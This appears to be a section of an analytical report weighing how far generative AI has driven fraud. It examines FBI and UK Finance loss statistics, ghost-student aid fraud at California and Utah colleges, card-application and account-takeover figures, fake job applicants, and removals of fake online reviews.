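Arup's loss of around £20 million is a poor guide to how often such losses happen. According to UK Finance, British victims lost £5.6 million in 2025 to CEO fraud, in which the criminal poses as a senior figure in the victim's organisation. That total covers 197 cases, averaging about £28,000 each, so it cannot include a loss as large as Arup's. The FBI received 135 complaints in 2025 of business email compromise that mentioned AI, with losses of $30 million, which another loss the size of Arup's would have nearly doubled.

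### The FBI's first count of AI complaints

In 2025 the FBI tagged 22,364 complaints as involving AI, or 2.2 per cent of all complaints. Losses in these cases came to $893 million, which was 4.3 per cent of all losses and equal to about a fifth of the $4.3 billion rise in total losses that year.

| Type of crime | AI-tagged complaints | Share of all complaints of that type | AI-tagged losses | Share of all losses of that type |
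|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support | 574 | 1.2% | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10 million | 4.8% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All crimes | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million | 4.3% |

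Investment scams account for 71 per cent of the AI-tagged losses. Scams that clone the voice of a relative in trouble get far more publicity, but the FBI puts losses to these "distress" scams at just over $5 million. The breakdown by crime is incomplete, since the types listed add up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million.

SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the total "a floor, not a ceiling" because victims often fail to notice AI. The FBI reasons similarly about investment scams. It says the gap between the $632 million in losses tagged as involving AI and the total of more than $8 billion demonstrates that many victims don't realise AI may be involved. The gap alone can't demonstrate that, because it would be the same if criminals had used no AI in the other cases.

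The FBI's AI tag can also include fraud committed without AI, so the tagged total is not necessarily a floor. The FBI applies the tag when a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Someone who put their savings into a fake AI trading robot would mention AI even if the fraudsters hadn't used it. So would someone who asked a chatbot whether the scheme was genuine. The FBI doesn't publish how many complaints are like this, but they are most likely to involve investment fraud. If they accounted for half of the tagged investment losses, the AI total would drop from $893 million to about $577 million.

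Even so, criminals probably use AI much more widely than the tag records. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to Southeast Asian crime groups that use forced labour. Every recently interviewed insider from these operations described using ChatGPT. If only half of the $7.2 billion went to groups that used it, AI played some part in $3.6 billion of losses, four times the tagged losses for all crimes.

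None of these figures estimates how much fraud AI caused, since the compounds were stealing billions before they had chatbots. AI could have accounted for a fifth of the year's growth in losses only if AI-tagged losses had been close to zero in 2024 and none of those in 2025 would have happened without AI. The FBI did not collect the figure for 2024, and by then the compounds were already using ChatGPT.

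The difference between this year's count and the next will also be hard to interpret, because people will mention AI more often in their complaints as they hear more about deepfakes. Awareness may already have affected the 2025 complaints. AI appeared in 2.7 per cent of those from people aged 17 or under and 1.6 per cent of those from people aged 60 or over, although differences in the crimes they suffer could also explain the gap.

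### British losses by type of scam

If AI has made scams more effective, losses should have grown most in the types of scam where AI is most useful. UK Finance's breakdown of APP fraud into eight types allows a rough test. In the first four rows of the table, the criminal diverts a payment that the victim intends for someone else, such as a supplier or their own bank. In the last four, the payment goes to the person the victim meant to pay, but that person is a criminal who does not deliver the promised goods, returns or relationship.

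| Losses, £ million | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police or bank impersonation | 90.9 | 137.3 | 109.8 | 78.9 | 67.9 | 55.5 | −49% |
| Other impersonation | 55.8 | 77.5 | 67.8 | 57.3 | 37.2 | 36.9 | −46% |
| Invoice and mandate | 68.8 | 56.7 | 49.5 | 50.3 | 43.1 | 41.3 | −17% |
| CEO fraud | 4.8 | 12.7 | 13.4 | 11.6 | 11.9 | 5.6 | −58% |
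| Investment | 109.4 | 171.7 | 114.1 | 107.8 | 158.1 | 221.5 | +94% |
| Purchase | 51.1 | 64.1 | 67.0 | 85.9 | 98.7 | 118.1 | +76% |
| Advance fee | 22.2 | 32.1 | 32.2 | 31.3 | 35.3 | 58.4 | +81% |
| Romance | 17.8 | 30.9 | 31.3 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 39.2 | +25% |

Losses from all four types of diverted payment were lower in 2025 than in 2022. Three were at their lowest since the series began in 2020, and the fourth, CEO fraud, was lower only in 2020. Losses from the other four types all reached record highs. Between 2022 and 2025, total losses from diverted payments fell by 42 per cent, while those from the other group rose by 79 per cent.

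How useful AI is to each type of scam doesn't explain this split. Voice cloning, deepfakes and fluent emails are well suited to impersonating a bank, a supplier or a chief executive, but those scams shrank. Losses from purchase scams rose by three quarters, although such a scam may need only a photograph of a car and a low price.

Bank controls explain it much better. Before a transfer, British banks check whether the name the customer has typed matches the name on the receiving account. A criminal who can clone a finance director's voice still has trouble opening an account in a supplier's name. In a fake investment, the victim has often never heard of the company and types whatever name the criminal gives, so the check finds nothing wrong. UK Finance says warning messages also do little to stop someone who trusts the person they are paying.

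The timing also supports this explanation. Losses from diverted payments fell by 15 per cent in 2022, when ChatGPT was available only in the last month of the year, and have fallen by 13 to 19 per cent every year since. If AI made these scams more effective, the effect was too small to stop losses from falling.

American figures suggest that the decline wasn't inevitable. People aged 60 or over reported losing $208 million to government impersonators in 2024 and $413 million in 2025, according to the FBI. More complainants gave their age in 2025, but that explains only a small part of the increase. Criminals in both countries had the same AI tools and worked in the same language. American losses also didn't all involve bank transfers. Scams in which a courier collects gold or cash from the victim's home, usually after a call from a fake official or technician, cost victims about $312 million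 in 2025. The contrast doesn't prove that British controls made the difference, since gangs may have moved from British targets to American ones.

AI is more likely to explain part of the growth in investment and romance scams, where criminals have to keep up a conversation. Romance scams come closest to the pattern we would expect if AI made those conversations less work. Between 2022 and 2025, cases rose by 74 per cent while the average loss fell from about £8,600 to £6,200, which suggests that scammers were pursuing less promising victims. But cases had grown by 25 per cent a year between 2020 and 2022, and have grown by 20 per cent a year since. AI may have helped to sustain that growth, but it did not speed it up.

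Investment losses doubled between 2023 and 2025. This fits the interviews, in which ChatGPT became a central tool in the compounds during 2024, but it fits the price of Bitcoin equally well. British investment losses peaked during the cryptocurrency boom in 2021, fell when prices collapsed, and rose again as they recovered. UK Finance says fraudulent adverts and social media posts are driving the increase. AI can make these, but UK Finance's figures don't record whether it did. Many victims also take a long time to report investment scams, which makes it harder to tell when losses began to rise.

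Changes in reporting may have added to the rise in reported purchase scams. Victims got back 62 per cent of their losses in 2024 and 78 per cent in 2025, the first full year of compulsory refunds, so they had more reason to tell their bank.

The two groups of scams are probably linked, because a gang that can no longer get payments past the name check has good reason to try fake investments instead. Some of the 79 per cent rise may therefore come from criminals who used to impersonate banks. Adding all eight types together removes the effect of such switching. Total APP losses rose by 19 per cent between 2022 and 2025, or about 4 per cent after inflation. If AI caused all of this net increase, it added roughly £20 million a year at 2022 prices, though it could also have caused large additional losses that better controls offset.

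## Fraudulent applications for jobs, student aid, credit and housing

In the scams described so far, a criminal persuades a person to hand over money. A fraudulent application targets an organisation that routinely gives out something valuable, such as a student grant, a credit card, a salary or a flat. The fullest records come from California's community colleges, which are public and admit nearly everyone who applies. Suspected fakes there rose from about a quarter of applications to about a third in 2024. The aid stolen rose much faster, then fell by more than two thirds after the colleges improved their screening. In Britain, criminals opened more card accounts in other people's names in 2025 than in 2022, but fewer than in 2018.

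### Identity, documents and answers

Most applications ask for an identity, documents that support it, and answers to questions. Generative AI makes all three easier to fake. It helps least with identities, because data breaches had already made real names and identity numbers easy to buy. It helps more with documents, especially since March 2025, when ChatGPT gained an image generator that produces legible text. It probably helps most with answers, because a chatbot can fill in a form, write a personal statement or do two weeks of coursework.

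AI can't create a history in records that somebody else keeps, which limits what a fraudster can do with a synthetic identity. Lenders want to see a credit history, so the fraudster typically borrows small sums in the invented name, repays them for months or years, and then borrows as much as possible and disappears. Software can produce the face and the payslip in seconds and may help one person manage many such identities, but each identity still needs time to build a credit history.

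Some applicants use a false identity. Others apply under their own name but claim a degree they never finished or a salary they don't earn, which can also be fraud under the *Fraud Act 2006*. A third group uses a chatbot only to polish a truthful letter, which deceives nobody about the facts. All three may send more applications now that each takes less work, and their letters may read much the same, so the share of applications written with AI doesn't indicate what share are fraudulent.

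### Fake students before ChatGPT

Criminals steal student aid by enrolling at a college under a false identity and applying for a grant or loan. The college deducts tuition and pays the rest to the "student" for living costs (Fortune, 2025), and the "student" then disappears. Community colleges suit this fraud because their low tuition leaves more to pay out and their online classes don't require anyone to attend in person.

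American investigators were counting these "ghost students" long before chatbots. The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General estimated that fraud rings probably took $187 million of federal aid between 2009 and 2012. It also reported that the number of suspected recipients rose by 82 per cent over those years. *Critics Assail Government's Response to Student Aid Fraud* (2014), from AACRAO, an association of college registrars, compares the loss with the $546 billion that the government paid out in the same period. That gives a fraud rate of about 3.4 cents per $100.

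The pandemic then moved classes online and added emergency relief grants. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, California's community colleges found that 20 per cent of recent traffic on their application portal came from malicious bots (Los Angeles Times, *Fake student bot accounts at California colleges*, 2021). The number of suspected fake aid applications soon passed 65,000 (Los Angeles Times, *More than 65,000 fake students applied for financial aid*, 2021). Staff at Chaffey College stopped a scam that would have cost about $1.7 million (CalMatters, 2021).

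These early bots were mostly simple scripts that submitted the same form over and over. The California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office's *Fraud Frequently Asked Questions* warns that people use "bot" for every kind of fake student, although humans take part in many of the frauds. Some fraud rings give real people a share of the aid for attending classes long enough to collect it. A rise in "bot students" after 2022 therefore does not necessarily mean that fraudsters used generative AI more.

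### California's fake applications since 2021

Suspected fakes were reported to be 25 per cent of the state's applicants in January 2024 and 34 per cent a year later. Journalists often start this series with 20 per cent in 2021, but that figure was originally a share of the portal's traffic, and a single bot can generate a lot of traffic without completing an application. The 34 per cent figure is also uncertain. CalMatters (2025) gives it for 2024, while other reports give 31 per cent.

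The rise during 2024 is more believable, and it is larger than it looks from the percentages. When 25 per cent of applications were suspected fakes, there were 33 for every 100 genuine ones. At 31 per cent there were 45, and at 34 per cent, 52. Suspected fakes therefore grew by roughly 35 to 55 per cent relative to genuine applications. Some of that growth may be due to better detection, as the colleges' finance chief, Ferguson, has suggested.

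These figures measure attempts, and very few attempts ended in theft. California's colleges reported 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024, according to an Associated Press analysis carried by Fortune. Those applications led to 223,000 suspected fake enrolments and at least $11.1 million in aid that the colleges couldn't recover. If a typical theft took $2,000, there were about 5,500 thefts, about one for every 200 fraudulent applications. The California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office says some applicants want only a college email address, which brings free or discounted services and can be used to send spam.

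The amount of aid stolen is a better measure of successful fraud. The table combines reports by CalMatters and Fortune with Local News Matters' *Community colleges use AI to fight fraudsters* (2026), which uses data from a public records request.

| Period | Aid lost to fake students | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 to December 2023 | about $6.5 million | $0.2 million |
| 2024 | at least $11.1 million | $0.9 million |
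| January to May 2025 | more than $13 million | $2.6 million |
| January to March 2026 | about $1.9 million | $0.6 million |

Monthly losses rose roughly elevenfold between the first period and early 2025. Better detection may explain part of this rise, as it may for the application figures, but only an enormous improvement could explain all of it. The losses were still a small share of total aid. In 2024, fake students took about 0.35% of the roughly $3.2 billion in federal and state aid that the colleges' students received.

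Losses then dropped in the summer of 2025, when many colleges began using AI software to screen applicants. CalMatters' *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* (2026) puts the loss for January to March at nearly $6.5 million in 2025 and about $1.8 million in 2026, a fall of 72 per cent. The 2026 figure will probably grow, because colleges can take months to recognise a fake student. In April 2025, they had reported about $3.7 million of that year's early losses. If the 2026 figure grew by the same proportion, it would reach $3.2 million, about half the 2025 loss.

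It is less clear how far attempts fell. Los Rios, the Sacramento district, suspected fraud in 64 per cent of its applications in early 2025 and about 12 per cent in spring 2026. But applications reach the district only after passing through the state's portal, whose filter had improved, so criminals could have sent as many as before, with the portal stopping more of them.

The fraud has continued. O'Connor and McWhinney reported in November 2026 that a district near San Diego had called in law enforcement and moved some online classes into the classroom (*Enrollment 'Fraud Ring' Forces Some Grossmont-Cuyamaca Online Classes to In-Person Instruction*).

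### What AI added to student aid fraud

College staff have little doubt that AI made the fraud easier. DeVore, a dean in San Diego, told Local News Matters that criminals could now steal aid on a larger scale with much less effort. According to the article, many scammers used AI to flood the colleges with bot students in early 2025. Some have since used deepfakes to put another person's face over their own during identity checks on Zoom. Officials catch many of them but believe others get through.

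Chatbots could help fake students avoid being dropped from a course. Dodge, a librarian at Berkeley City College, asks students in her online course to introduce themselves on video. In 2023, a handful never did, and she could drop them in the first week, before they qualified for aid. In spring 2025, four suspicious students instead sent written introductions whose generic prose reminded her of ChatGPT. She wasn't sure enough to remove them, and they kept submitting generic assignments. According to CalMatters, one later appeared on camera but waited for a phone to translate each question and gave nonsensical answers.

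Her account is one teacher's suspicion, but the mechanism is plausible. A script can fill in an enrolment form, but before chatbots, a criminal had to write coursework that looked like a student's attempt or pay someone else to write it. If AI can keep hundreds of fake students in class until the college pays out, it raises the share of fraudulent enrolments that succeed as well as the number attempted.

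Other methods rely little on AI. When the Los Angeles district let homeless applicants leave out their address, thousands of applicants suddenly claimed to be homeless. Some criminals pose as under-18s, whom the state's main identity-checking service doesn't cover. Others call the help desk to take over former students' accounts, or complete one or two courses honestly before enrolling full-time and disappearing with a larger payment.

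Utah's experience suggests another cause. The Utah Office of the Legislative Auditor General's *Enrollment Fraud in Higher Education* (2026) links the state's surge to a 2023 decision to end application fees for residents. Fraud had already spiked at Salt Lake Community College after it waived its own fee. Some admissions directors had asked to keep the fees because they deterred fraud.

The $11.1 million stolen in California in 2024 works out at about $9 per fraudulent application, so a $10 fee would have cost the criminals more than they took, unless they applied more selectively. California considered charging up to $10 but dropped the idea when fraud declined. Free applications and cheap AI also reinforce each other, since a program that can submit thousands of forms is worth little if each form costs $10. Separating the two effects would require comparing colleges that kept their application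 fees with colleges that didn't.

Fraud attempts do harm even when they fail. Utah's institutions may have paid $834,000 to fake students in 2025 and 2026, and their staff spent an estimated 15,000 hours on the problem. At $40 an hour, that time would be worth $600,000. Fake applicants also booked appointments with academic advisers and took places in required classes, which left real students on waiting lists.

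### Federal estimates of student aid fraud

National figures for student aid fraud range from a few million dollars to a billion, mainly because they measure different things. In December 2025 the U.S. Department of Education (2025) said it had prevented more than $1 billion of fraud since January, but it didn't explain how it calculated that figure. It also said that nearly $90 million had gone to fraudulent recipients, including more than $30 million to dead people and more than $40 million to companies using bots as fake students.

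The $1 billion figure is for money that criminals did not get, so it depends on how much the department assumed they would have taken. In June 2025 its new checks had flagged almost 150,000 suspect identities, which works out to about $6,700 each, close to a full year's maximum grant for a low-income student. The real average may be far lower. *Potential Fraud Involving FAFSA from Dependent Students with Unusual Parent Data* (2026), by the department's Office of Inspector General, examined aid applications in which the same parent's identity appeared on the forms of three or more students. After excluding likely relatives, it found 12,026 student identities that were probably fraudulent. They had received almost $3.5 million in the 2024–25 award year, or about $290 each. At that rate, 150,000 suspect identities would have received about $44 million.

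A billion dollars is hard to reconcile with what colleges report, although the inspector general looked at only one pattern of fraud and other schemes may have been more lucrative. The department later claimed to have prevented $171 million of fraud in California alone, while the colleges there had lost a little over $30 million since 2024. Kodithala, whose company N2N sells screening software to the colleges, told CalMatters there was "no basis for those numbers". He estimated that N2N had prevented more than $34 million since the previous summer, though he has a commercial interest in that figure.

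In April 2026 the U.S. Department of Education added real-time identity screening to the federal aid form. By June it was crediting the screening with preventing another $100 million of fraud (*U.S. Secretary of Education Linda McMahon Issues Statement*, 2026). Stricter screening raises the amount of fraud prevented even if attempts do not increase.

Estimates of actual theft show little sign of a sharp national rise. The inspector general's office has investigated more than $350 million of ghost-student fraud over five years, or about $70 million a year, its head of investigations told Good Morning America. The estimate for 2009 to 2012 was $47 million a year, or roughly $64 million at recent prices. The comparison is loose because the old figure is a statistical estimate of probable losses, while the new one covers only cases that investigators know about, so true losses could have risen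 much more. Losses in California certainly rose much more, though from a low starting point.

A consistent yearly count would help. The California State Auditor's *California Community Colleges* describes an audit meant to compare the number of fictitious students with total enrolment for each year since 2020.

### Credit cards and other new accounts

British banks count card accounts that criminals open in someone else's name using stolen or fake documents. UK Finance includes only successful frauds, in which the bank or customer lost money. In an account takeover, shown in the last column, the criminal gains control of an existing account.

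| Year | Fraudulent card applications | Losses | Average loss | Account takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 28,203 | £29.4 million | £1,040 | 35,588 |
| 2019 | 18,953 | £17.4 million | £920 | 35,212 |
| 2020 | 12,940 | £15.1 million | £1,170 | 21,605 |
| 2021 | 16,183 | £10.9 million | £670 | 22,570 |
| 2022 | 16,687 | £17.3 million | £1,040 | 65,377 |
| 2023 | 20,795 | £31.8 million | £1,530 | 121,650 |
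| 2024 | 24,407 | £19.5 million | £800 | 90,919 |
| 2025 | 21,141 | £16.1 million | £760 | 82,030 |

Fraudulent applications rose by 46 per cent between 2022 and 2024, which is consistent with an effect from AI. But they had more than tripled in 2018 without it, and they fell by 13 per cent in 2025, when popular image generators became good at lettering and so at forging documents. Losses were 7 per cent lower in 2025 than in 2022, even before adjusting for inflation.

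Account takeovers offer a rough comparison. If forged documents and fake faces were driving card fraud, fraudulent applications should have grown faster than takeovers, because opening an account requires proof of identity, which the holder of an existing account has already given. Between 2022 and 2025, fraudulent applications rose by 27 per cent and takeovers by 25 per cent. AI might have helped with both, for example by writing the phishing messages that capture passwords. But the largest proportional jump in takeovers came in 2022, when they nearly tripled, and ChatGPT was available only for the last month of that year.

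Attempts may have risen much more, and the banks may have stopped them. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which both sell fraud detection, say that criminals use deepfakes when opening accounts and submit false selfies to identity checks, but they don't say how often. The statistics may also miss many synthetic identities. When a card issued to an invented person goes unpaid, nobody complains of identity theft, and the lender may write the balance off as an ordinary bad debt.

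In the United States, Javelin's survey found a steeper rise in new-account fraud, in which a criminal opens an account in a real person's name. The number of victims rose from 4.2 million in 2024 to 5.4 million in 2025, which Biometric Update reports as a 31 per cent increase, with losses of $7 billion. Javelin attributes the rise partly to AI.

Javelin's survey is too small to establish that the number of victims rose from 4.2 million to 5.4 million. With 5,000 respondents representing 265 million adults, those estimates correspond to about 79 and 102 respondents. Even if the fraud rate had not changed, two random samples of that size would differ by 23 or more victims about one time in eleven. The rise may well be real, since Javelin also found more victims of account takeover, but its size is uncertain.

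The survey can't show that AI was responsible either, because victims almost never see the applications made in their names. At College of the Canyons in California, some learned that an impostor had enrolled as them only when debt collectors pursued them for unpaid tuition. They couldn't say whether the impostor had used a chatbot, a forged licence or just a stolen identity number. TransUnion, Fiserv, Plaid and Mastercard supported Javelin's study, and all four sell services that help companies check identities or prevent fraud.

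### Jobs and rented homes

Employers face the same three kinds of applicant as colleges and lenders, but honest use of AI makes the effect on fraud harder to judge in hiring. Suppose an employer receives 200 applications for a vacancy, two of them under false identities. Then chatbots lead honest people to apply for twice as many jobs and fraudsters to apply for four times as many. The employer now receives 404 applications, eight of them fake. If it can't tell which are fake, its chance of hiring a fraudster rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. Fake hires only double when fake applications quadruple, because honest applications also increase and the number of jobs stays the same.

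A survey of recruiters would mostly pick up the quadrupling. Recruiters who say they have met a fake candidate are usually describing one they caught, while a convincing fake gets hired without being detected. Such surveys measure attempts and awareness better than they measure success.

AI can also make hiring less reliable without any fraud. Suppose half of all applicants are suited to a job, and that before chatbots 80 per cent of them wrote a tailored cover letter, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Of the applicants who sent tailored letters, 80 per cent were then suitable. If chatbots raise the shares writing such letters to 90 and 85 per cent, that figure falls to 51 per cent, almost the same as for applicants overall. An employer might easily blame disappointing hires on dishonest candidates when the cause was that tailored letters no longer helped to identify suitable ones.

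The best-known fake employees are North Korean programmers who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and earn money for their government. The scheme has succeeded, but it began before ChatGPT. The US government warned employers about it in May 2022, and a month later the FBI warned that applicants were using deepfakes in interviews for remote jobs. Chatbots can help such a worker write a CV, answer an interviewer and do the job. The scheme may still need an accomplice in the right country to receive the company's laptop and keep it connected, and an account to take the wages. The loss is hard to measure in money, since the company may have received competent work for its salary while exposing its systems to a hostile state.

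Fraud in applications for rented homes and secured loans is also hard to measure. A tenant who doubles his income on a forged payslip has committed fraud, but if he pays the rent every month, the landlord may never find out. If he stops paying, the landlord sees arrears, which also rise when rents go up or people lose their jobs. Mortgage and car lenders have the same problem when borrowers exaggerate their earnings. The national series described earlier don't count false rental applications, and figures from companies that sell document checks have the usual weaknesses of vendor data. A landlord or lender could get a better estimate by checking stated incomes with employers for a random sample of accepted applications from before and after 2022.

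## Fake reviews

Few victims report fake reviews, because someone who books a bad hotel after reading one usually never learns it was fake. The main counts come from the websites that publish reviews, which record how many they remove. Trustpilot, where customers rate businesses, removed 6.1 per cent of the reviews submitted in 2023 and 11 per cent in 2025. AI may have contributed to that rise, but better detection could explain all of it. Writing the text was already a small part of the cost of a fake review.

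### Refunds for praise

Before ChatGPT, Amazon sellers bought reviews mainly through private Facebook groups. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) found about 23 such groups a day between March and October 2020. Each group averaged 16,000 members and 568 requests from sellers a day, or about 13,000 daily requests across all groups, though many may have been repeats. The reviewer bought the product and gave it five stars, and the seller then refunded the price through PayPal, sometimes adding a commission. Sellers wanted reviews realistic enough to get past Amazon's filters. The researchers did not see any sellers buying negative reviews of rivals' products.

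Agents often matched sellers with reviewers, known as "jennies". According to *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021), the participants regularly cheated one another. Some jennies took the seller's refund and then returned the product to Amazon for a second refund. Some agents kept the refund for themselves, and the unpaid jennies took revenge with bad reviews. Similar markets served other platforms. *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores* (2019) identified 43 providers, some selling reviews and others running exchanges.

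On sites that don't require a purchase, a seller of fake reviews mostly needs accounts. The consumer group Which? found a business with a Trustpilot score of 4.9 from 974 reviews. People who had never reviewed any other business had left 91 per cent of its five-star ratings. First reviews made up only about a third of all Trustpilot submissions in 2025, so the much higher share here suggests that somebody created accounts to review this business.

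Platforms' own removals give a rough baseline for the share of reviews that were fake before ChatGPT, though nobody knows the actual share. Tripadvisor judged 4.4 per cent of the 30.2 million reviews posted in 2022 to be fake, Travel Tomorrow reported. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) puts Trustpilot's usual removal rate at about 6 per cent a year. The true shares were probably higher, because these figures leave out fakes the platforms missed. Amazon reviews written in exchange for a refund would have been especially hard to catch, since a real customer had bought the product.

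### Which costs AI removes

Generative AI makes the text of fake reviews almost free. The average Trustpilot review is 33 words long. At the prices Lerman and colleagues list, generating a million reviews of that length with an OpenAI model would have cost about $90 in March 2023 and about $26 in July 2024, not counting the prompts.

But writing the text was never the main expense of a fake review on Amazon. Suppose a seller refunds a $20 product and pays the reviewer a $5 commission. If a chatbot saves the reviewer five minutes, they might accept $4 instead, but somebody still has to buy the product. The purchase earns the review a "verified" label, which shows that a sale took place but not that the praise is sincere. *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* (2021) warns that researchers who treat verified Amazon reviews as truthful may be training their detectors on some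 fakes.

Fraudsters also have to get past filters that check much more than wording. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, says its software uses hundreds of signals, including how active a user has been. In 2025 it put warnings on business pages after detecting, for example, many suspicious positive reviews from a single internet address. A chatbot can vary the wording of a thousand reviews, but it doesn't supply a thousand internet addresses or accounts with a believable history. AI agents that can operate a browser might build such histories by posting harmless reviews for months, which would remove a bigger obstacle than writing the text.

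AI should therefore help most on sites where people can post without proving that they bought anything. Even there, sellers still use the older methods. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers using Facebook to offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews. Yelp found more than 1,100 groups, posts or individuals trying to trade or pay for reviews in 2025, 45 per cent more than in 2024, although it may also have searched harder. If writing the reviews had been the main obstacle, AI would have given sellers less reason to keep paying people.

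AI may also make fake reviews more valuable, because shoppers now ask chatbots for recommendations and chatbots draw on review sites. A study for Trustpilot found that 804,491 AI answers about brands cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as any other review site, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). A business that improves its rating with fake reviews might therefore influence customers who never visit the review site.

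### Removals as a share of submissions

The table shows removals as a share of reviews submitted. The Trustpilot figures come from SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*, 9Colonne, and NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). The 2024 Tripadvisor figures come from Hospitality Today's *Trust in travel* and 10 Minutes News for Hoteliers (2025). The Google Maps total is the number of reviews Google published plus the number it blocked or removed. The number blocked or removed comes from Google's *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy* and PPC Land, and the number published in 2024 comes from Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Maps 2024* (2025). The Yelp figures come from Yelp's annual reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

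| Platform | Year | Removed or blocked | Submitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | 2023 | | | 6.1% |
| Trustpilot | 2024 | 4.5 million | 61 million | 7.4% |
| Trustpilot | 2025 | 7.8 million | 70 million | 11% |
| Tripadvisor | 2022 | about 1.3 million | 30.2 million | 4.4% |
| Tripadvisor | 2024 | 2.7 million | 31.1 million | 8.7% |
| Google Maps | 2024 | 240 million | about 1,240 million | 19% |
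| Google Maps | 2025 | 292 million | about 1,290 million | 23% |
| Yelp | 2023 | about 0.9 million | 22 million | 4% |
| Yelp | 2024 | about 0.6 million | 21 million | 3% |
| Yelp | 2025 | about 2.4 million | 22 million | 11% |

Reported levels of fake reviews aren't comparable across platforms, because Google counts every review that breaks its policies, not only fake ones, and Yelp's figure includes all reviews from accounts it closed for breaking its rules.

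Trustpilot's removal rate rose by half in one year. If the true share of fakes stayed the same, Trustpilot must have missed at least a third of them in 2024. That is quite possible, because it had only just begun using software that looks for signs of bought reviews. TechInformed reported that Trustpilot attributed the rise in 2024 partly to this kind of improvement in detection. But in its annual results, published by DirectorsTalk as *Trustpilot delivers strong FY25 growth with expanding margins and AI momentum*, the company also reported "increased fake review volume" and linked the change to AI. Trustpilot has evidence that outsiders lack, though it also markets itself to investors as "the trust platform for an AI world".

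Tripadvisor's rate of fake reviews roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024, but suspected AI text explains little of the increase. Tripadvisor (2025) removed 214,000 reviews as AI-generated. These would make up at most about 16 per cent of the increase, assuming that it counted all of them as fraudulent and had removed none in 2022. It removed another 360,000 because hotels and other businesses had rewarded their staff for collecting praise, which can be done without AI. Paid reviews, where AI-generated text should help most, made up only 2.1 per cent of the fakes in 2024, or about 57,000. That was more than double the 24,521 removed in 2022, but still fewer than one in 500 submissions.

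Tripadvisor told NBC DFW that continued improvements to its system were the bigger reason for the rise in detections. It also reported a 34 per cent fall in attempts to post fake reviews, according to PhocusWire, even though removals rose from 2 million in 2023 to 2.7 million in 2024. If both figures are right and cover the same years, Tripadvisor must have roughly doubled the share of fakes it caught. It is unclear how it could know that, since it can't count the fakes it missed.

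Google's removals were growing quickly before chatbots. They rose from 55 million in 2020, according to Google's *A look at how we tackle fake and fraudulent contributed content*, to roughly 170 million in 2023. The 2023 figure follows from Search Engine Land's *Google credits Gemini for better detection of fake business reviews*, which puts the 2024 total about 40 per cent above the year before. Removals grew by about 46 per cent a year up to 2023 and 31 per cent a year afterwards. Growth slowed as AI spread, as it did for American fraud losses, although the first period includes ChatGPT's first full year.

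Much of Yelp's increase from 3 to 11 per cent may come from a single scheme. In 2025 the company removed 889,800 fake accounts connected with airline phone-support scams, and closing an account for deceptive behaviour also removes its reviews. If each of those accounts had posted two reviews, they would explain the whole increase. The share of reviews that Yelp's software did not recommend, usually because it classified them as unreliable, barely changed, going from 16 per cent in 2023 to 18 per cent in 2024 and 17 per cent in 2025.

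Amazon doesn't publish enough to calculate a rate of fake reviews. It blocked more than 275 million suspicious reviews in 2024, according to *Amazon intensifies the war against fake reviews* on ZonWizard, a blog for Amazon sellers. For 2025, Telangana Today's *Amazon blocks millions of fake reviews, seizes 15 million counterfeit products* (2026) gives the number only as "hundreds of millions".

### New laws on fake reviews

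The law changed during the same period. In the United States, an FTC rule that took effect in October 2024 bans businesses from creating, buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones. In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has applied to fake reviews since April 2025. According to Business Quarter, it requires any business that publishes reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake reviews and those that hide a commercial incentive.

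These laws should reduce fraud by making it riskier, but they also give platforms a reason to remove more reviews. The British duty began early in the same year that Trustpilot's removal rate jumped, and Trustpilot earned 40 per cent of its revenue in Britain that year. Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million in March 2026 over the authenticity and representativeness of its reviews, and the company said it would appeal. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, according to Osborne, though it has made no finding. A platform under such pressure may well remove doubtful reviews that it would once have left up.

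### AI text from honest customers

Yelp and Tripadvisor identify only a small share of reviews as AI-written. Yelp filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected cases in 2025, or 2.3 per cent of submissions. Tripadvisor counted 214,000 in 2024, or 0.7 per cent. Neither platform gives an error rate with these totals. If Yelp's filter wrongly flagged one in 100 human-written reviews, it would produce about 220,000 false alarms a year, nearly half of its total. At Tripadvisor, a false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent could account for the entire count.

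The filters could also miss most AI reviews. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) concluded that neither people nor machines could tell AI-written product reviews from genuine Amazon reviews. One likely reason is that reviews can be very short. A tenth of the Amazon reviews it examined had fewer than four words.

Even a perfect detector of AI text would not show which reviews were fake, since a guest who really stayed at a hotel may ask a chatbot to translate or write up a few notes. Yelp bans this even when the experience is genuine. Tripadvisor's head of trust and safety told PhocusWire that removing AI text helps users avoid a "sea of sameness". That is a reason to dislike such reviews, but it doesn't make them false. If 2 per cent of Yelp's reviewers were honest customers who used a chatbot, they would have written 440,000 AI reviews in 2025, close to the number Yelp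 filtered out. That level of use is plausible given how many people were using AI to write consumer complaints by 2024, although people have less reason to use it for a short review.

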